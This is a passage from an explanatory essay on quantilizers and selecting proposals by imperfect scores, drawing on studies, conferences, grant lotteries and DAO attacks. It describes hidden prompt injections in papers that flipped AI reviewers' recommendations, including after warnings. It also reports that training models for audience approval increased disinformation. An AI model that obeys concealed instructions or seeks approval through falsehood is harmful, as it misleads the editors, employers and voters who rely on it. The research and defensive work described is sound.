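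Accuracy with debate stayed roughly flat, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above accuracy with random evidence. Even at its best level of optimization, debate beat random evidence by at most 2.9 points. The experimenters concluded that the opponent mainly kept the advocate away from rare misleading sets of squares.

Some optimization made the evidence more useful. The judge's own accuracy on the whitened digits was 58.0% with random squares and rose to 79.5% at an intermediate level of optimization, because the advocate picked more informative squares. It then fell to 72.0% at full optimization. Five of the six image sets showed this rise and fall, which resembles the Goldilocks law of Marklund and colleagues.

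These results don't show that a quantilizer protects a judge from strategic proposers, because the quantilizer here limits the proposer. A city choosing between flood plans can't make the firms that submit them optimize less. It can only control how it reads and chooses, for instance by judging each plan on a few pages picked at random. Random sampling works for images because random squares usually point towards the right answer. But if only one page of a hundred-page plan covers pump maintenance, a reader who sees four random pages will miss it 96% of the time.

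The experiment also differs from Taylor's set-up in that the advocate draws only its evidence at random, not its claim. Her bound therefore limits how often the judge sees any particular set of squares, but not how often the claim is false.

### What changed when the judge learned

In a second set of tests, the judge kept learning while the agents tried to persuade it. At each step, the agents found the best evidence against the current judge, and the judge then adjusted towards the true answer. The agents didn't quantilize, though they searched only 1,296 of the possible plays per image.

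When the judge could see the advocate's claim, the lone advocate's accuracy was 94.4% on the original digits and 75.5% on the whitened clothing images. Against the frozen judge, a maximizing advocate reached 90.4% and 50.6%. The comparison is rough because the searches and judge designs differed, but the gain on the clothing images is large.

Debate lost its advantage, with two-turn debates within about one point of the lone advocate on both sets of images. Four-turn debates were worse, and the experimenters couldn't explain why. The judge had learned to accept the advocate's claim almost every time. This was reasonable because the advocate usually did best by telling the truth, since the judge would have lowered its confidence if the squares had exposed a false claim.

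This suggests that correcting the score may help a selector more than adding randomness or an opponent. However, the judge could improve only because it learned the true class of every image right after each decision. A city learns how a flood plan performs only years later, and only if it builds the plan. Even then, it might not recognize the plan's hidden harm if the pumps failed for what looked like an ordinary reason.

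### Choosing the best of N answers

Selection by an imperfect score is cheaper to study with language models. In Best-of-N experiments, a second model, called a reward model, assigns the score.

Drawing N answers and keeping the best (best-of-N) is similar to quantilizing with q = 1/N. An answer can be selected only if the model writes it, and the chance that it appears at least once in N attempts is at most N times its base probability. Best-of-N therefore has the same cap as the quantilizer, and its expected hidden harm is at most N times the average harm of the model's answers.

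Best-of-N usually departs less from the model than that cap suggests. When N is 20, all 20 answers fall outside the top 5% about 36% of the time. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of log N − 1 + 1/N on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between Best-of-N's answers and the model's usual ones. For a quantilizer, this divergence is log(1/q). By this measure, the best of 20 strays no further than a quantilizer with q of about 13%.

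A selector could use the same method on submissions by picking 20 at random and taking the best. If a fraction ε of submissions is planted and these always outscore the others, one of them wins unless all 20 picks miss them, so the risk is 1 − (1 − ε)^20. For a fair comparison with a quantilizer, we can choose the q that gives the same average score. If scores are normally distributed and we ignore the planted proposals' effect on the average, q is about 7.8%.

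| Planted share ε | Best of 20 random picks | Quantilizer with q = 7.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 13% |
| 5% | 64% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% | 100% |

The quantilizer is safer than Best-of-N when few proposals are planted, but less safe when many are. Neither gives much protection once 5% of the pool is planted.

Experiments confirm that stronger selection can make answers worse. Yu and colleagues had Llama 3.2, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, write up to 512 answers to each question. They compared three ways of choosing an answer: by the reward model's score alone, by that score minus their penalty for unusual answers, and by the penalty alone, which favours the most typical answer. They report the percentage of questions for which the chosen answer was correct.

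| Questions | Score alone, best N | Score alone, N = 512 | Score and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the school mathematics questions, the penalty prevented nearly all of the decline. On the two harder sets, the selector did better when it ignored the score and took the most typical answer. The penalty also worked reasonably well on kinds of question it had not been trained on, since Yu and colleagues had trained it only on school mathematics.

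In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, though it didn't follow the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. An unusual format was a useful warning sign in this experiment because nobody was trying to hide anything.

A softer version of Best-of-N draws one of the N answers at random, giving higher-scoring answers a better chance. Aminian and colleagues find that this reduces the damage from inaccurate scores, especially when the scores are very inaccurate. Unlike a quantilizer, it takes account of the size of the differences in score. Suppose each extra point multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7, and 19 of 20 answers score 0. The remaining answer has an 89% chance of being drawn if it scores 5, and is almost certain to be drawn if it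 scores 10. A proposer who can push an answer's score far above the rest can therefore make it almost certain to be selected, unless the selector caps the scores.

All the candidates in these experiments came from one model that had no stake in the outcome. The experiments measure how often selecting by a bad score yields a wrong answer, and a wrong answer to a mathematics question is easy to recognize once someone checks it. We can't learn from them how often a selector would pick a good answer with something harmful attached.

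### Submissions that manipulate an AI reviewer

Other experiments leave out the random draw but include submissions altered to sway the judge. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, simulated the review of medical papers. They started with one urology paper and made three more versions, with flaws in the methods, the results or the discussion. Three commercial AI models reviewed each version 30 times in every condition, with and without a manipulation that human readers wouldn't notice.

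The manipulation raised the rate at which the models recommended acceptance from 0% to nearly 100%. One model's average score rose from 2.50 to 5.00 on a scale from 1 to 5, another's from 3.14 to 4.85 and the third's from 4.00 to 4.99. Asking the models to be strict didn't help much. Two of them still recommended acceptance every time, and the third recommended minor revisions every time but also raised its scores.

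This experiment provides better evidence about hidden harm than most, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each paper and could check whether the models noticed. The models found all the flaws in a paper 18.9% of the time without the manipulation and 8.5% with it. For flaws in the methods, the rate fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. Sometimes the models identified flaws and still recommended acceptance.

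The fall in detection matters for a selector that screens proposals for harm before it ranks them. In the competition with ten planted proposals in a pool of 1,000, a screen that catches 56.3% of them leaves about four. If manipulation reduces this rate to 25.6%, about seven remain, and the maximum chance that the selector picks a planted proposal at q = 5% rises from about 9% to about 15%. So when the same AI model screens and ranks proposals, a single trick can both help a proposal past the screen and raise its score.

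The experiment used only one base paper and relatively small models, but Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, found a similar weakness with 180 real manuscripts on critical care and cardiology. Four AI models first recommended accepting or rejecting each manuscript. The researchers then altered the manuscript to push the model towards the opposite recommendation, and later repeated the test with a warning to the model to disregard such attempts.

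The models changed their recommendation in 84.4% of cases, and in 76.8% after the warning. These overall figures are misleading for our purposes because the models had initially accepted most of the manuscripts, so most of the alterations pushed towards rejection, which no author would want for their own paper. The warning's effect looks different when the two directions are separated.

| First recommendation | Cases | Changed after manipulation | Changed despite the warning |
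|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 643 | 86% | 81% |
| Reject | 77 | 75% | 40% |
| All | 720 | 84% | 77% |

The warning nearly halved the success rate of the manipulation that an author would have reason to use. Even these figures may be too high, because each model reviewed each version only once. The models accepted 89% of the manuscripts at first, so they might have accepted some of the rejected ones on a second reading without any manipulation.

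The models also differed widely. Without the warning, Claude Opus 4 changed its recommendation in 57.2% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in all of them. With the warning, DeepSeek-V3 detected the manipulation in 61.1% of the manuscripts but still changed its recommendation in 99.4%. Claude Opus 4 detected it in 98.8% and changed its recommendation in 38.9%. Detecting an attempt and resisting it are evidently separate abilities, so a selector should probably have another system remove suspicious material before it reaches the judge.

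The models in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool. A quantilizer would limit the effect of such tricks only while few proposers used them.

### Judges that prefer a particular writer

An author can also gain an advantage without trying to deceive anyone, by using a writing tool the judge favors. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They had several language models write their own versions and then evaluate the results.

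Most of the models favoured their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The models favoured their own writing less consistently when the alternative came from another model. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own writing, while GPT-4o showed no steady preference.

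Xu and colleagues also tried telling the evaluator to ignore where a résumé came from, and having it vote alongside smaller models that were worse at recognizing their own writing. These two remedies reduced the preference for AI-written résumés by 17% to 63%, depending on the model.

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when every applicant uses AI. They had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, in 414,000 evaluations in total.

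When the evaluators saw only the letters, the most popular writer scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and the least popular scored 0.53 points below. For comparison, evaluators who saw only the CVs scored strong candidates about 2.25 points above moderate ones. When the evaluators saw both the CV and the letter, the most popular writer's advantage shrank to 0.12 points. Small models that run on a laptop, which applicants without a subscription might choose, came last in both conditions.

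Pagan and colleagues then gave the weaker candidates letters from one model and the stronger candidates letters from another. In the worst pairing, the choice of model alone displaced about two of 25 strong candidates, even though the evaluators saw the CVs. The preferred letters tended to differ in measurable features that applicants could learn to imitate, such as readability and closeness to the wording of the job advertisement.

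A small advantage like this would matter more with a selector that keeps only the top 5% than with one that keeps the top half. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a writing tool shifts the distribution of an average applicant's score up by 0.3 standard deviations. If few others use the tool, the applicant's chance of being in the top half rises from 50% to 62%, about a quarter more. Their chance of being in the top 5% rises from 5% to 9%, nearly 80% more.

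Both hiring experiments kept the candidates' qualifications the same. They show that style can move a proposal up the ranking, so tuning a proposal's style can displace better ones. They weren't designed to test whether proposals that gain from their style are more harmful. One precaution they suggest is scoring submissions partly on facts that authors can't easily restyle, such as those the CV supplied here.

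### Competing for approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, come closest to answering whether tuning itself adds harm. They trained two language models, each with 8 billion parameters, to win over an audience with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. An AI model played 20 audience members with different personalities.

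For each product, candidate or story, the model being trained wrote two messages, and the audience voted for one. In the simpler form of training, the model learned to write more like the winner. In the other, it also learned to predict what audience members thought of each message. A separate AI model then compared the messages with the source material and looked for misrepresentation, disinformation and other faults. Human reviewers checked that these judgments were accurate.

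The results below are for the second form of training. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Setting and fault | Model | Gain in wins | Messages with the fault, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
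| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasize the relative increases. The largest, 188.6%, is for disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, and amounts to about three more posts with disinformation in every hundred. Populist language in campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media also increased for both models. These faults increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

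There were two exceptions. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, so winning approval doesn't always require falsehood. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more popular. Under the simpler training, misrepresentation in the pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while their win rate rose by less than 0.1 points, so the selector got more hidden harm with almost no benefit.

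The selection was also mild. Each training example was the better of two messages (Best-of-2), which is roughly comparable to a quantilizer with q = 50%. Stronger selection might add more falsehoods, but the experiment didn't vary the strength of selection. Comparisons with the untrained models don't separate the effect of seeking approval from other effects of the extra training, either.

To see whether the results depended on using a simulated audience, El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, one from before training and one from after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but it doesn't show whether the false claims were the reason.

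Of these experiments, this one has the clearest counterpart to the flood plan that leaves out the hospital. The audience's votes were the score, and the falsehoods were a harm that nobody asked for and the votes didn't count. But the falsehoods were hidden only from the audience. The AI model that checked the messages could find a false claim about a smartwatch case by reading the product description, but a checker in the flood competition would have no such description to reveal the rigged pumps.

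## What happens in real systems that select from human submissions

Conferences, public agencies and research funders choose from what people send them, and some of those people cheat. These selectors' records give rough figures for the planted share ε, which the calculations so far have had to assume. Most of the selectors accept some fraction of their pool, and that fraction can stand in for q, although none of them is a quantilizer.

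### Papers with concealed instructions to AI reviewers

A large machine-learning conference receives around 20,000 papers. Volunteers score them, and many of these reviewers have papers of their own in the pool. Some reviewers have an AI model write their reviews, whether or not the rules allow it. Semafor mentions a 2025 AI conference where 21% of the reviews were probably AI-generated. If a paper has four reviewers and each independently has a 21% chance of doing this, there is a 61% chance that an AI model writes at least one of the reviews. So an author who can sway the model has a good chance of having it review their paper.

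In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post work before peer review, contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. *Nature* independently found 18 such papers, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*.

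The authors disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. One at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the text inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo defended such text as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, checked this defence against the concealed text in 18 papers. In every case the text would have helped the author, although a trap for lazy reviewers could use any instruction that exposes them, such as one to review a completely different paper. Ten papers asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The other three gave the AI model an outline of strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses it could mention.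 Many used nearly identical wording, which suggests that authors copied the idea from one another, and Lin does not assume that all of them meant to deceive. These are tuned proposals, since the text was meant to raise the score and nobody has shown that the research itself was harmful.

A researcher at Nvidia suggested the idea on social media in November 2024, and Smithsonian magazine describes a paper from that December that already contained such text. Journalists didn't notice until the following July.

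Eighteen papers is a tiny share of the pool. arXiv was receiving more than 20,000 papers a month, so this was about one in 10,000 of those posted between November and July. But Lin calls the count a lower bound, because authors could put the text in the version that reviewers see and remove it before posting the paper publicly. ICML's organizers had reported finding concealed instructions in accepted papers, yet a scan of all 3,257 papers accepted in 2025, described in *PhantomLint* (2025), found no genuine case in the published files. If the scanner missed nothing, the share in those files was probably below 0.1%. The share in the files that reviewers received could have been much higher. (Web searches for the same study also turned up 65 CVs with concealed instructions, so job applicants use the trick too.)

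Two discoveries in 2026 show that concealed text is removed before journal publication often enough to matter, but not always. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found concealed text in a figure in a preprint. The journal version didn't contain it. Another paper still contained concealed text when a biomechanics journal published it, and the publisher, Taylor & Francis, confirmed a retraction in November, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). In July 2025, Lin had found no case in a peer-reviewed journal.

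Nobody seems to have produced a better count since. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey from September, still relies on the 18 preprints. It also reports that rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. Searching for concealed text would not detect this kind of rewriting.

### What the conferences did about it

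ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now forbids such text. One offending paper is grounds for rejecting everything its authors submitted, even if some of them didn't know about the text. In September 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* listed South Korean guidelines that also ban it.

The ICML penalty is most effective at deterring authors with many papers. Suppose each paper has a 27% chance of acceptance, and concealed text would raise one paper's chance to 50%. An author with only that paper gains by cheating unless the chance of getting caught is above 46%. An author with five papers would lose all of them if caught, so a 15% chance is enough to remove the gain. The penalty would be less effective against someone who plants one proposal under a borrowed name, because they have little else to lose.

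Conferences have also used concealed text to detect reviewers who use AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML 2026 added a hidden instruction to every paper, asking any AI model that read it to include two phrases in its review. The organizers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by chance. They caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had explicitly agreed not to use AI. ICML then rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of these reviewers.

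The trap was easy to evade and publicly known for almost the whole review period, so it probably caught only careless reviewers. Its success is also relevant to the laboratory tests of AI reviewers, which used models from 2025 or earlier. Shortly before the submission deadline, Agarwal and colleagues found that most frontier models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If organizers can influence a reviewer's AI model this way, authors probably can too, though getting a model to include a harmless phrase may be easier than getting it to give a better verdict.

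The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a side effect of a similar trap that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS used in 2026. Sören Auer, a reviewer who converts papers to another file format, saw the hidden text and at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had put it there. He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper. When organizers add hidden text to every paper, reviewers can no longer treat it as a sign of cheating.

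A third conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), published enough figures to compare with q. It received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355, or 27.4% (ICLR, 2026). It rejected 779 without a full review for breaking rules on procedure or content, partly because many papers cited publications that don't exist. An automated system flagged suspicious references, and at least three people checked each flagged paper.

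Those 779 papers were 4% of the pool. Invented references often indicate careless AI use rather than an attempt to raise a paper's score, so 4% is a poor estimate of the share of papers tuned to score well. But if all 779 had been tuned well enough to outscore the rest and nobody had caught them, they would have filled about 15% of the accepted places. A quantilizer draws one finalist at random, whereas a conference accepts them all, so here ε/q limits the tuned papers' share of the programme rather than the chance of drawing one.

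ICLR also had a leak that showed how quickly people act on new information. A user exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the identities of authors and reviewers. The organizers immediately began receiving reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment. They reset all scores to what they had been before the discussion period and assigned new area chairs, the senior reviewers who recommend decisions.

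### Flooding the pool

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the pool consists of grant applications, which panels of scientists score. NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled lead investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications under their own names in a single round. From September 2025, it accepted no more than six applications per investigator per calendar year. It mainly cited the strain on its review process, and also said that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas.

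Ground News' *NIH Warns Researchers to Avoid AI in Grant Applications* reports that NIH's limit of six applications per applicant affects only 1.3% of applicants. But a small group can hold a large part of a pool if nothing limits its entries. In an extreme case where 1.3% of applicants send 40 applications each and everyone else sends one, the small group has 35% of the pool. With a limit of six, it has 7%. NIH has typically funded about a fifth of applications, so the group could in principle take every grant without the limit, and at most about 37% of them with it.

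NIH's limit is weaker than giving each person equal total weight, which would leave the group with 1.3% of the weight, but it is easier to administer. It can work because investigators apply through institutions that know who they are. arXiv also had a cap on preprints by October 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

Public consultations usually have no such check. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021).

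A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments. NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021) puts its cost at $4.2 million, which comes to about 50 cents per comment, and reports that the Attorney General fined companies. The internet providers had hired contractors to collect support, and Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that the investigation found no evidence that the providers knew the contractors were inventing it. On the other side, one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

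Fake comments therefore made up 81% of the pool, and one person's fake comments made up about 35%. The FCC wasn't picking a single comment from this pool. If it had been, no value of q would have helped, because even a random draw would return a fake one 81% of the time. US agencies have to consider comments, as Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) points out, but they don't have to follow the majority. Millions of copies of one argument add little to an agency's understanding, though they can misrepresent public opinion and make the genuine comments hard to find.

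The fake comments of 2017 often repeated one another, which helped investigators. A language model can word every comment differently. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments received before he withdrew them. When he later asked people to tell machine-written comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. Weiss used GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models, so cost and skill are even less of an obstacle now.

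### Malicious proposals in blockchain organizations

Planted proposals in the strict sense, meaning those that hide a harmful result, are easiest to find in blockchain organizations. In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), holders of the organization's digital tokens vote on proposals, usually with one vote per token. A proposal is often a computer program with a description of what it does. If the proposal passes, the program runs and can move the organization's money. Since the code and votes are usually public, anyone can check later what the voters could have known.

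Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency designed to stay at one dollar, lost about $182 million in April 2022 to an attacker who submitted two proposals that seemed to be about a donation to Ukraine. Voting normally took about a week, but an emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority pass a proposal after 24 hours. After a day, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to get more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposals, emptied the organization's funds and repaid the loan. This all happened within one transaction, so other voters had no time to respond to the vote. The attacker kept roughly $80 million. When Beanstalk restarted that August, only a small group of keyholders could carry out approved changes.

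The attacker both wrote the planted proposals and controlled the score, and a quantilizer's bound allows for that. The small size of the pool is a bigger problem. The planted proposals were numbers 18 and 19 in Beanstalk's history. Beanstalk voted on each proposal separately, and most of the earlier ones were long settled, but if we treat all 19 as a single pool, the planted share ε was about 10.5%. A quantilizer that kept the top half would pick a planted proposal up to 21% of the time, and one that kept the top 10% would certainly pick one. Small pools like this are common in governance, and a single planted proposal is a large share of them.

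The attack on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, is closer to the flood plan with the rigged pumps. In May 2023, someone submitted a proposal and said it used the same logic as one that had already passed. Its public code also contained a function that let the author replace the program after the vote. Voters approved the proposal, and the author used the replacement to create 1.2 million votes for themselves, against about 700,000 legitimate ones, which gave them control of the organization. They took about 480,000 tokens, worth roughly $2 million, but couldn't reach the money that users had deposited in the service's pools. Within a week, they had handed control back through another proposal.

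The voters had the information they needed to detect the harm, but they had no reason to look for it. The proposal's resemblance to a trusted one helped hide it. A penalty for unusual proposals, like the one Yu and colleagues tested on language models, might well have rated this proposal as safe.

Other attacks are made openly. In July 2024, a group of token holders in Compound, a lending service, proposed moving 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million, into a product the group had designed. Earlier attempts had failed, but the group needed to win only once, like the patient planter who enters every round. A security adviser had warned publicly that the effort was an attack on the organization. The proposal still passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, and the group gave up the plan only after negotiations.

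Feichtinger and colleagues surveyed a decade of such incidents in *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024) and found that many attacks exploit the human side of governance, while security audits concentrate on code. Auditors might have caught the extra function in the Tornado Cash proposal, but they would have found nothing wrong with the Compound proposal, where the danger was in who turned out to vote. Because the survey starts from known attacks, it can't show what share of all proposals is malicious.

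### Funders that draw lots

The existing practice closest to a quantilizer is the partial lottery for research grants. In 2022, the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began using one for its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000. Its Fellows judge whether each application meets a quality threshold, and the Academy then allocates the awards at random among those that do.

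British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes the first three years. The number of applications rose by about 70%, from 600 or so before the lottery to over 1,100 in the latest round. Around 60% passed the threshold each time. The mix of applicants also changed:

| Group | Share of applications before | Share of applications after | Share of awards before | Share of awards after |
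|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 19% | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% |

Researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, together with independent scholars, received 87% of the awards, up from 85%. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it can't yet tell how good the funded research was.

These shares understate the response because the whole pool grew. If the latest round is typical, applications from Asian and British Asian researchers rose from about 80 to about 210. This fits Kim's model of South Korean tutoring, in which a wider draw attracts newcomers and so raises total spending. One of the Academy's aims was to make applying less time-consuming, but it hasn't reported how long applicants spend.

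New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots for its Explorer Grants in 2013. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants, and most of the 126 who replied said the lottery had not changed how much time they spent on their applications. Only 39% of those invited replied, and they may not have remembered accurately. Still, we would expect this result if applicants had to meet the same standard with or without the lottery.

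The steady 60% pass rate is harder to interpret. The newcomers may have been about as good as the earlier applicants, the assessors may have adjusted their standards to the pool, or applicants may have learned what the threshold required and tuned their proposals to it. A pass rate can't distinguish that tuning from better research. There is also no comparison group, so applications might have risen for other reasons, such as publicity for the trial or a shortage of other grants.

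If we treat the 60% as q, the lottery is very safe by a quantilizer's standards. With a planted share of 1%, each award has at most a 1.7% chance of going to a planted proposal, compared with 20% when q is 5%. But if quality follows a bell curve and the assessors measure it perfectly, the average finalist is only about 0.6 standard deviations better than the average applicant, compared with 2.1 when q is 5%.

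But the Academy makes many awards at once. Suppose there are 1,100 applications, 11 of them planted, and 200 awards for the 660 that pass. If all the planted ones pass, about three of them win on average, and the chance that none wins is 2%. The Academy can tolerate that because each mistake costs at most £10,000, but a city that adopts one flood plan can't spread its risk across many choices.

Other funders use lotteries more sparingly. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only among applications near the funding line that its panels can't separate on quality, and it funds the strongest applications outright. Applicants therefore still have an incentive to push their scores well above the line, and a planted proposal with an outstanding score would be certain to receive funding. A lottery caps every proposal's chance of selection, as a quantilizer does, only if it includes the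 top-ranked proposals.

Applicants seem to tolerate selection by lottery. In Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the British Academy's chief executive said that rejected applicants accept the result more readily. That may help a selector keep honest people in the pool, which would lower the share of planted proposals.

### How the observed shares compare with q

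The shares in these cases range from about one in 10,000 to more than four in five. The following table shows some of these shares divided by three values of q: the flood competition's 5%, ICLR's acceptance rate of about 27%, and the 60% that pass the British Academy's threshold. Each result is the highest possible chance that a single draw from the finalists picks one of the submissions in question.

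| Submissions | Share of pool | q = 5% | q = 27% | q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints known to contain concealed instructions | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| The same, if only one in 100 came to light | 1% | 20% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| ICLR papers rejected for breaking rules | 4% | 80% | 15% | 7% |
| Beanstalk's two planted proposals out of 19 | 10.5% | 100% | 39% | 18% |
| One student's net neutrality comments | 35% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
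| All fake net neutrality comments | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows differ only in the number of undetected cases, which nobody knows. Journalists and researchers found the preprints by searching public files for telltale phrases, so they could find only authors who used familiar wording and left it in. ICML's trap likewise caught reviewers who pasted in an AI model's answer without reading it. A firm that hides a clause in a maintenance annex would appear in none of these counts. The observed shares are therefore lower bounds, and probably least reliable for the planters who would do the most harm.

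The bottom rows come from pools where entering took almost no money or effort and nobody checked identities. The problems that ICLR and NIH detected were much smaller, and both deal with people who have a professional reputation to lose. A selector can make entry harder and require identity checks before it receives any proposals, whereas q affects only what happens afterwards.

The selection rule would also change the share of strategic submissions. People in these cases were responding to conferences that accept every paper above a line, or to votes decided by a majority. Of these pools, only the British Academy's lottery shows how people respond to a random draw. With 200 awards for 660 finalists, an honest application there is worth about £3,000 on average to someone who reaches the draw. A finalist's place in the flood competition is worth $200,000, which would justify much more effort.

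## Whether human origin still makes a proposal safer

MIRI expected a base distribution of likely human actions to keep a quantilizer's strategies safe and predictable. People also write the proposals in a submitted pool, so the pool may seem to inherit that safety. Whether it does depends on four things that human origin was expected to supply:

1. People have a limited ability to find options that score well and do great harm.
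2. They don't know the selector's score.
3. They act independently, so their mistakes and schemes rarely coincide.
4. There is a record of how much harm ordinary human plans do.

Someone who plants a proposal undermines the first two. When authors search and write with a capable AI system, all four become doubtful, even if every author is honest.

### The case for human proposers

In her proposal for quantilized debate, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that people's limited ability can make a quantilizer safer. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Kosoy worried that a superintelligent debater might find words that stop the judge from reasoning at all. She proposed quantilizing what the debaters say, and one of her candidate base distributions was a learned imitation of human debaters. People almost never hit on such words, so the quantilizer would rarely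 use them either.

Her argument rests on the assumption that a bad answer that survives an opponent who points out all its flaws is harder to produce than a good answer. If so, some range of q gives good answers. She thought the assumption was solid for the question of how to solve AI risk. Nobody worries about finding a bad plan that looks good by accident, and she found it hard to imagine humans producing one "even on purpose".

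Suppose 5% of human answers are genuinely good, one in 10,000 is deceptively good, and the rest score lower. At q = 5%, the selector has at most a 0.2% chance of choosing a deceptive answer. At q = 0.01%, that chance could be 100%. A wide range of q values is therefore both safe and useful, but the range narrows as deceptive answers become more common relative to good ones.

There is some evidence that an opponent helps a judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about a text they couldn't see, with help from AI experts who could. They were more accurate when two experts argued against each other than when a single expert advised them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested debates about code and logic, found that debate helped mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers, and that most of the benefit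 came from the critic's first message. But it recommends first checking whether the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the 2026 image experiment found little benefit from debate once the judge could learn.

Kosoy's assumption is less plausible in the flood competition, because adding one harmful clause to a good plan takes hardly any extra skill. It is more plausible for plans whose harm can't be separated from what makes them attractive. The assumption also requires an opponent who would find the harmful clause.

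### Searching before submitting

An AI assistant can change how common both good and deceptive plans are in Kosoy's argument. If it makes good plans ten times as common and deceptive ones only twice as common, the selector can use a larger q than before and still get a good plan. The danger is that an assistant asked for a high score will find plans that exploit flaws in the scoring.

The quantilizer itself does little searching. Each halving of the options is one bit of selection, so keeping the top 5% is log₂(20), or about 4.3, bits. In general, a quantilizer adds at most log₂(1/q) bits, because it makes no option more than 1/q times as likely. At q = 5%, it has roughly the power of a superintelligence that sees 20 random human proposals and can choose one of them but can't add a scheme of its own.

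*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about quantilizing the output of a model trained on human text, argues that these bits of selection require many samples. Each extra bit doubles the number, so 10 bits take about 1,000 samples and 20 bits about a million. According to the post, a larger model trained for longer is likely to be more competitive. A selector limited to a few bits has a similar reason to want proposals that are already the result of a lot of search.

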